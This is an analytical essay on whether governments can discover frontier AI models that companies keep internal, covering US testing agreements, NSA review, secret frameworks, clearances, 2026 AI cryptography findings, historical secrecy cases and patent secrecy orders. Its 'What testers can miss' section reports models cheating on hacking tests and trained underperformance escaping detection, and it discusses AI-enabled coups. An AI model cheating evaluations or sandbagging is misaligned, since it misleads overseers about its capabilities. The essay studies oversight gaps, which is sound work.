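In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce Department body, test their models before and after release. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and both companies later renegotiated their agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

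By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can find capabilities the usual safeguards would block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Forty evaluations in about 20 months is roughly two a month across all developers, and the total includes tests of models already on sale. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models they trained in that time, so the figure can't show what share CAISI tested. Outsiders may also hear less about the tests from now on. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, sent to two White House officials on 26 June, concerns reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

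President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), had given the NSA a leading role. It directed agencies to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask for a ruling on a model they are still building, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

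Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. That distinction matters when the agency can buy or borrow the model. A company that keeps a model to itself in effect avoids both the handover and the assessment, because the NSA cannot benchmark a model it cannot access.

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. These centres could correct a wrong judgement about a model a company submitted, but would be no more able than the NSA to find a model the company had not submitted.

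### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a framework setting out how developers and the government would work together. It was meant to cover confidentiality, protection against insider theft, and the choice of trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework around the start of August and decided to show it only to participating companies.

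Protect Democracy, a non-profit that goes to court over what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government sent it 132 pages within two weeks. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people in the discussion. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials are choosing which products companies can sell without oversight from Congress.

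On 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages of another 30 records. It had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, almost all emails, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

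The first of those 28 messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use unreleased models while they were still writing the rules. All the messages concern models that a company wanted to share with customers, and the government's descriptions of them give no hint of a model that would stay inside the company.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

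VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no model or company and does not explain what a rejection involves. The June order did not create a power to forbid releases, so officials may be relying on persuasion or other laws. They had already used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic over Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to the model as a result.

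If VandeHei is right, officials may have seen some of the unreleased models that look hidden from outside and asked the companies not to release them.

### Models never meant for release

The June order works best for a model that a company plans to give customers. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when the leak revealed that a few customers were testing it. If the order had applied then and Anthropic had offered officials the full 30 days, they could have had the model as early as the company's own researchers did.

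Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, so the 30 days before its release to partners would never have begun. Anthropic could still have asked the NSA for a ruling on the model or shown it to CAISI, but the order gave it no reason to. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a system that was outstanding at designing training methods but ordinary at breaking into computers might not count as covered. In practice, though, the same programming skill tends to help with both.

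CAISI's agreements may also cover models that companies do not plan to release. Some of the models it had tested by May "remain unreleased", but NIST does not say whether their developers were about to sell them or had decided not to. VandeHei's report is also unclear on this point. Officials can reject a model only if a company has proposed to do something with it, usually to release it. After a rejection, the company could presumably keep using the model for its own research.

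By May, CAISI had announced agreements with five developers, but not with Safe Superintelligence, which has never released anything. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary scheme with mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Mandatory review would help expose hidden models only if the requirement took effect when a model was being trained or used internally.

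### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to assess it too, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

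The auditors report to that committee, not the government. Because the monitoring starts during training, an auditor could easily come across a model the company never means to sell, and would be one of the few outsiders with a reason to look. But the accord's published terms contain no instruction for auditors to inform officials, and a company would normally bind them to confidentiality. An auditor can also check whether controls work by examining a sample of models, without seeing a full list.

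Financial auditors have a stronger duty. Since 1995, if the auditor of a listed American company finds a serious illegal act and the company's leaders fail to deal with it, the board has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. A similar clause for AI auditors would have to cover more than illegal acts to be useful here, since keeping quiet about an internal model is usually lawful.

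The companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive called it "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

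The task force that oversees the accord is also planning a way for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". This system should shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, but it would not produce a report about a hidden model that had behaved well.

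### What a clearance obliges people to report

A security clearance lets a person see classified information, and nearly all the duties that come with it serve to protect that information. Cleared Americans sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose it. Under rules in force since 2017, they must report foreign travel, close contacts with foreigners, arrests and serious money problems. They must also report some worrying behaviour by other cleared people, such as mishandling secrets or suddenly becoming rich.

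None of these duties covers an employer's ordinary business secrets. An AI model that a company builds with its own money is normally unclassified private property. An engineer with a top-secret clearance could work with a hidden model every day and fill in every government form truthfully without mentioning the model. The NSA has proposed requiring clearances for some cryptography work, so more AI researchers may come to hold them, but that alone would not change what holders have to report.

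An engineer who told the government anyway could get into legal trouble for revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of the law or help investigate one. An engineer who merely thought the government ought to know about a model might not be protected.

Companies that do classified work must report suspected spying, suspicious approaches to cleared staff and changes in ownership. Government inspectors visit to check how these companies protect classified material, but they have no general right to search research computers that aren't used for classified work.

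Security clearances make it easier for company staff to talk with officials. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise on the use of its models at the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Officials who meet these researchers regularly can ask what is coming next, and the researchers can answer if the company approves. OpenAI's demonstration of Strawberry to national security officials in 2024 suggests that companies sometimes want to share this information. A company that didn't want to share it could tell its cleared staff to discuss only the project they were working on.

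### Former officials and part-time soldiers

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. As NSA director, he announced the agency's AI Security Center, which belongs to the part of the NSA that works with private companies, according to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*. A board member can ask executives about internal models more freely than a government tester can. But board members owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders and must keep the company's secrets. Nakasone has no general duty to brief the NSA on OpenAI's research.

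Former officials may still make deception riskier. They know whom to call, and executives who planned to mislead the NSA would have to hide the plan from a former director of the agency or persuade him to go along. Former officials can also help a company with something to hide, because they know which facts would alarm their former colleagues and how much the agency is likely to notice.

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil (then OpenAI's product chief), Andrew Bosworth (Meta's chief technology officer) and Bob McGrew (who had led research at OpenAI). The Army said it would keep them away from matters in which their companies had an interest. That rule protects the Army from favouritism, and it probably also discourages the officers from discussing what their companies are building. Reserve service does not entitle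 the Army to a civilian employer's trade secrets.

### Informants and the limits on domestic spying

Leading AI companies are targets for foreign spies, which gives the FBI a reason to stay in touch with them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software to benefit China. To build such a case, investigators have to learn what the thief took and why it was valuable. A company hiding its best model would therefore have a motive not to report that the model had been stolen. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to its staff forum, even though it was not known to be hiding a model at the time.

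The FBI's guidelines also let agents recruit informants before they have evidence of a crime, provided they have an authorised purpose, such as protecting the country from espionage. Curiosity about a company's lawful research does not qualify. But an engineer whom the FBI had asked to watch for Chinese recruiters might well mention an extraordinary new model. There is no public information on whether the FBI has such informants inside AI companies, and there would be none either way.

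An informant is only useful if he or she knows the secret. Suppose the FBI had three informants, chosen at random, in a company of 5,000. If 500 employees knew about a hidden model, there would be a 27% chance that at least one informant was among them:

1 − (1 − 500/5,000)³ = 27%.

If only 50 employees knew, the chance would be 3%. But agents do not recruit at random, and one source close to the chief executive would be more useful than a dozen elsewhere.

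Other intelligence agencies have less freedom at home. The CIA has no police or internal security powers, and a 1981 executive order generally bars intelligence officers from secretly joining American organisations unless they follow procedures approved by the attorney general. A company incorporated in the United States usually counts as a "US person" in surveillance law. Officials normally have to convince a judge that such a company is probably acting for a foreign power before they can intercept its communications on American soil for intelligence purposes. A criminal wiretap requires probable cause to suspect one of a list of serious crimes. Officials could not meet either standard just by showing that a company was keeping a model to itself.

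The NSA could still lawfully learn about a hidden model from abroad if Chinese spies stole details of it and discussed them over a channel the NSA was monitoring. Analysts must conceal the names of Americans in many reports, but the rules allow exceptions when a reader needs the name to understand the intelligence. Kokotajlo expects China's government to find out about a secret AGI project before the American public does. If he is right, monitoring China may be one of the US government's better ways to discover such a project.

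### Party branches and state shareholders in China

Chinese officials have more ways to get inside an AI company than American officials do. China's filing rules for AI services are compulsory, while the United States relies on voluntary review because Congress has not authorised anything stronger, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes. The Chinese rules exempt purely internal models, but officials have other channels into the companies.

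The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations and citizens must assist the state's intelligence work. The state also gains access by buying shares. In 2021 a state-backed company took a 1% stake in one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. An official could therefore ask several people about a Chinese developer's best internal model, and they would find it hard to refuse.

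A government still has to know that something exists before it can ask about it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered one of the most serious software flaws ever found, in Log4j, free software that much of the internet used. Alibaba reported it on 24 November to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry heard about the flaw 15 days later, on 9 December, from someone else, even though Alibaba had party members throughout the company. The ministry punished Alibaba's cloud business by suspending a partnership with it for six months.

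Party branches also vary widely. Many are run by the company's own managers, who have as much to lose from official interference as their colleagues, and a branch that mostly organises study sessions may not understand a model's test results. A Chinese company would find it harder than an American one to refuse to answer its government's questions, and more dangerous to lie. It is less clear that Beijing would hear about a new model sooner than Washington if neither government asked.

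### What testers can miss

Even a tester who has the right model may misjudge it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to break the rules of hacking tests. Asking the models about it afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating, so testers cannot rely on a model's own account of what it did. Such cheating does not help a company hide capabilities, however, because it makes a model look more capable than it is.

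The opposite problem, a model performing below its ability, matters more for concealment, and testers have not reliably noticed it in experiments. In a 2025 exercise run by the same institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Testers did better when they could train a model further instead of only questioning it, but that takes more time and deeper access than a short visit before release usually allows.

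A company could simply give officials an earlier version of its best model, which would perform consistently because it really was weaker. Testers who used the model over the internet could not independently confirm that the company's researchers were using the same one. They could ask for records of recent training runs and compare them with what the cloud companies had supplied, but the developer can decline under a voluntary agreement.

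Testers learn nothing about a hidden model from the test results of another model on the same network. Even officials working inside the company would need a list of its training runs to know what to ask for. Testers can partly get around this problem by asking ordinary questions about the models they do see, such as which system produced the training data. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to produce training data, so an honest answer about any model trained on its output would have revealed that Model 2 existed. A developer could refuse to answer, which would itself be informative, or lie and risk prosecution.

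## Telling one part of the government and not the rest

A developer that answers CAISI's questions honestly has told only one office. The officials there may share the information or agree with the company to keep it quiet. In 2026, three AI companies told two federal bodies that their models were making surprising progress against the mathematics behind encryption. The public heard about it months later, and none of the published accounts mentions a briefing for Congress.

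### The cryptography findings of 2026

Most secure internet connections rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which are based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve them, so since 2024 the US government has been publishing "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics. In June 2026 President Trump set deadlines for federal agencies to switch, the last in 2035. If AI found a faster attack that works on ordinary computers, those deadlines could be much too late.

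According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been privately discussing this possibility since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA was alarmed, partly because Chinese spies might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

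The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's mathematical results of 6 October, more than 300 of them, had made some of the world's leading cryptographers fear similar advances against encryption. These cryptographers had guessed the direction of the research from public results, apparently without knowing that the companies had already gone to the NSA.

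Anthropic stopped its cryptography research in October and Google largely stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers not to use the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) adds that any such work was to stay "need-to-know".

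The Information revealed Chen's instruction on 30 November. The same day, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards. It had already shown this work to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who found that the attack did not threaten systems in use.

Two days later the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, so the published research unintentionally helped hide the unpublished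 findings.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew about the unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Three companies tell the NSA and CAISI | Some company staff and some officials |
| October and November | The companies stop or restrict the research | More researchers, though some may have known only that the subject was off limits |
| 30 November | The press reports OpenAI's restriction | The public could see a precaution at one company |
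| 2 December | Three agencies warn the public | Everyone could learn that findings existed; Cloudflare, which protects many websites, had received a briefing |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the NSA's request for a pause | The public learned of the NSA's part in it |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | The two companies confirmed that the findings were theirs |
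| 6 December | Reuters reports Google's pause and the NSA's proposed rules | The public learned what the NSA wanted next |

In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say their researchers separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. But they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

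Staff at three rival companies and officials in at least two agencies kept the secret for between about ten weeks and a little over five months, depending on when in the summer the talks began. That is a long time, given how interesting the secret was to reporters.

### Where the accounts differ

The published accounts disagree about who paused and when the NSA asked them to. Reuters' sources say that all three companies stopped, VandeHei says it is unclear whether they all did, and the joint statement mentions restrictions but no pause. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times placed the NSA's request "in recent weeks". *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the order in the week of the public warning, which cannot be right if Anthropic stopped in October for the same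 reason. The NSA may have made more than one request.

It is also unclear what the companies found. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that someone had broken P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet. Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known encryption library, came to suspect something similar from the list of algorithms the NSA told operators to remove in its guidance. The Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA. These accounts are compatible if the weakness affects elliptic curves more than RSA, but nobody has confirmed that.

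NIST, the Commerce Department agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, made only one statement, on 3 December, which named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private findings. Since CAISI is part of NIST, at least one office in the agency had known for months. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

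The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Officials could argue that a company's report about its own research isn't an intelligence activity. That argument is harder to make about asking companies to stop work because a foreign power might steal it. The committees may have had a classified briefing, so the lack of any public mention is only weak evidence that they did not know.

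### The atomic bomb and seven members of Congress

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Congress paid for it, but hardly any members knew what they were paying for. At first the Army used money from broad wartime budgets. When the project needed too much for that, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his colleagues told three House leaders about it in February 1944 and four senators that June. The seven, who came from both parties, helped get the money approved without telling the other 524 members what it was for.

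Harry Truman came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project as a senator. He led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in June 1943 it was asking about a huge plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned him and asked him to leave the matter alone, and Truman agreed. He picked up hints of a powerful secret weapon but received no full account, even after he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson mentioned the project to him on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died and Truman became president. Truman received a detailed briefing on 25 April, less than 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

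Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its funding. There is good evidence that officials worried about Congress. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. Keeping legislators uninformed protected the project from them but did little to protect it from spies. Kokotajlo also says that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did, which is true of nearly all members, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing design details to Soviet intelligence.

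The project eventually had to tell a few legislators because it needed their money. Privately funded AI companies like Anthropic and OpenAI never have to do so for that reason, because they raise their money from investors and customers. The NSA can also discuss their research with them without asking Congress for a new budget. If officials and executives want to keep a capability between themselves, they won't have to tell even seven members of Congress to get funding.

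### The telephone companies after 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The programme also collected, in bulk, records of who had contacted whom. The NSA needed access to telephone and internet networks, which several companies, including AT&T, provided. Qwest refused to hand over its call records because it doubted that the request was legal.

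The White House decided who else could know about the surveillance programme. The NSA began briefing the leaders of the two intelligence committees on 25 October 2001. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, counts 17 briefings for members of Congress before the press exposed the programme. But the members could not discuss what they heard with colleagues or their own experts. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult either. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in case he ever needed to prove that he had objected.

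Just as few people knew in other parts of the government. On the court that approves intelligence wiretaps, only the presiding judge knew about the programme. In the Justice Department, one lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions that it was legal. When his successors gained access, they found serious flaws in his reasoning. In March 2004 several senior officials were ready to resign over the programme, and Bush changed part of it. A few more executive-branch lawyers had achieved more than two years of briefings to Congress did, because the lawyers could read the documents and threaten to leave.

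The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. A month later, the Congressional Research Service concluded that limiting the briefings to so few members of Congress appeared inconsistent with the law. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the telephone companies. In July 2008 Congress ended most of them by granting immunity to companies that had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president.

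Unlike the telephone companies, which helped the government watch others, the AI companies in 2026 were reporting on their own work, and nobody has accused them of breaking the law by doing so. Still, the earlier case gives executives a reason to confide in a powerful agency and to get its requests in writing, because the companies that cooperated escaped most of the legal consequences. Some of the members of Congress who approved their immunity had received the secret briefings.

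### What companies and officials gain from a small circle

Kokotajlo gives protection against whistleblowers as a company's reason for telling the president about a secret AGI project. The NSA reviews unreleased models and sometimes delays their release, so a developer may also bring it useful news in the hope of an easier review of its next product. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the government's role in the cryptography case, saying on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when".

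Telling an agency can delay a company's work, however. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to the pause, which frustrated researchers, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, a pause of that length would use up about two-thirds of the lead in the affected field. A company that expects a report to lead to a pause has a reason to report less next time, or to wait until its work is finished.

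The rules that the NSA was considering in early December would give companies less choice. According to Reuters, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The first look would apply only to discoveries, so a company could comply fully without saying anything about the model that made them. The company would also have to recognise that a finding was significant, and the NSA would have trouble proving that the company had withheld one.

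A clearance requirement would also limit who inside the company could know about the research. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens and would need exemptions. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A smaller group of researchers, all legally bound to secrecy, would be less likely to leak to the public. If the rule worked, the NSA would learn more about this research, at the expense of almost everyone else's knowledge of it.

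Officials have their own reasons to keep a secret within one agency. Every extra person who knows may leak it, and news of a weak cipher can do damage before anyone exploits the weakness. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply after the December warning. The agency that hears first also gains influence over the others. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography, but in this case the NSA asked for the pause, issued the detailed guidance and drafted the rules.

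Because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting systems, it might use early access to exploit a weakness before the owners of the affected systems knew about it. Wheatley quotes Soghoian telling Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In 2026 the agency warned the public, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. That is some evidence that the agency's defensive side had more influence, but nobody outside can tell whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and used them.

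### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 treating Anthropic as a threat. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the court cases in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

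Four days later Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic paused its cryptography research for the NSA that month. So the Defense Department was defending its view that Anthropic was a security risk while one of its agencies relied on Anthropic for warnings about the nation's encryption.

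This is strong evidence that agencies do not follow a single policy towards a company, but weaker evidence that some know things others don't. The director of the NSA answers to the secretary of defense, and Pentagon leaders may have known about the cryptography findings all along. Still, a company in such a dispute has every reason to give sensitive news to an office that values its help and avoid one that might use the news against it in court. An official who asks whether "the government" knows about a model may get a truthful yes from a company that has told only friendly offices. New York can share its confidential AI reports with other government bodies, which could inform a few more of them if it decides to do so.

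### Who should know about a dangerous capability

Stix and colleagues feared that a few people with sole access to a strong AI system could use it to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this danger exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. If one project were far ahead, the few executives or officials who controlled it could set a very large number of copies of its AI system to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. Their opponents would have weaker systems and might not know they needed to prepare.

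Telling the president would not remove this danger, because a head of state already commands the army and the police and may be the person best placed to misuse the system. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several independent groups to know what the strongest systems can do, and more than one to have access to them. By that standard, the number of people who know matters less than whether they can check one another. The seven leaders in Congress could have held up the money in 1944, while Rockefeller could only write a letter in 2003.

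The argument depends on a very large lead, and no company is known to have one. Executives with a two-month lead would still face courts, soldiers and competitors with nearly equal systems. Codebreaking may be an exception, since even a modest lead could let a small group read the messages of judges, journalists and political opponents without leaving a trace. The surveillance programme of 2001 shows that officials can use such abilities against people in their own country with very little oversight, although its stated purpose was to find terrorists.

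The danger of publishing some findings is a good reply to Davidson and his co-authors. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods in the summer, attackers could have started using them at once, while defenders would have needed months or years to replace their encryption. Even the two companies, which knew about the problem first, do not expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. They say finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. VandeHei calls the private cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

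That reply justifies hiding the method, but telling the intelligence committees that a method exists would do little to help an attacker. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

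Fear of leaks is a poor reason not to tell the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. Known leaks at AI companies suggest a rate of 0.0015 leaks per person per year. At that rate, telling eight more people would add a risk of about 1.2% a year, or 0.4% over four months. If politicians were ten times as likely to leak, the added risk over four months would be about 4%. Hundreds of company employees who already knew would pose a much greater risk.

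## Secrecy orders and the state's claim on private discoveries

VandeHei reported that the NSA asked AI companies in 2026 to pause their cryptography research. Two older American laws let officials give orders about private discoveries instead of making requests. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

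### How a patent application becomes secret

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes the description, but its staff first compare the application with a list of sensitive technologies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the 1971 version, which includes inflatable boats and solar generators. The government keeps the current list secret, so an AI company can't check whether it covers training methods.

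The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets two tests for inventions in which the government has no stake. The commissioner of patents shows an application to defence agencies if publishing it "might" harm national security. An agency can request a secrecy order only if it thinks publication "would" harm national security, but the commissioner must then issue the order. The Defense Technology Security Administration circulates applications to the armed services and defence agencies and collects their recommendations, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. The Energy Department also reviews applications.

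*Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the USPTO's manual, describes three types of order. The mildest works like an export control and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain friendly countries, including France. The second requires the owner to treat the invention as classified material. The third bans disclosure to anyone without written permission, though the office often relaxes this ban.

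An order covers the invention in any form, so the inventor can't publish a paper about it instead. Unless the order allows it, a company can't disclose the invention to employees who don't already know about it. If a foreign citizen working in the United States does know, the company must report that person to the patent office without telling them about the order. An AI company with many foreign researchers might have to report many names. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

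An order normally lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed every year for as long as the agency believes the national interest requires. The owner can ask the patent office to lift the order. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) notes that the office forwards these requests to the defence agency for a decision. If the request is refused, the owner can appeal to the secretary of commerce.

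Owners can also claim compensation once the office has found that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the owner and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for more. The 1980 House report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* called this right "more illusory than real" (quoted in Nestor).

Most orders cover inventions that the government made, paid for or has some other stake in. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes the patent office's counts in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

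| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

In fiscal 2025 there were 18 "John Doe" secrecy orders, and the total number of orders in effect reached 6,543, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, after none in the previous four years. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the usual number at about 50 orders for 600,000 applications a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024. Even 356 orders is about one for every 1,700 applications. The counts don't include the subjects of the inventions, so they don't show whether any order covers AI.

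### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Ordinarily, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, as FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains. Restricted data is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who produces it, a rule lawyers call the born-secret doctrine. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a secret, and could face up to ten years in prison for sharing it with reason to believe that this would harm the United States.

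The act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to describe it to the government within 180 days, unless they have applied for a patent on it. An inventor who doesn't report breaks the law, but officials can enforce the requirement only if they find out about the invention.

### KMS Fusion and SILEX

In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, sent the physicist Keith Brueckner to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. His later calculations suggested that lasers could compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fused and released energy. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS Industries, who set up KMS Fusion to develop it.

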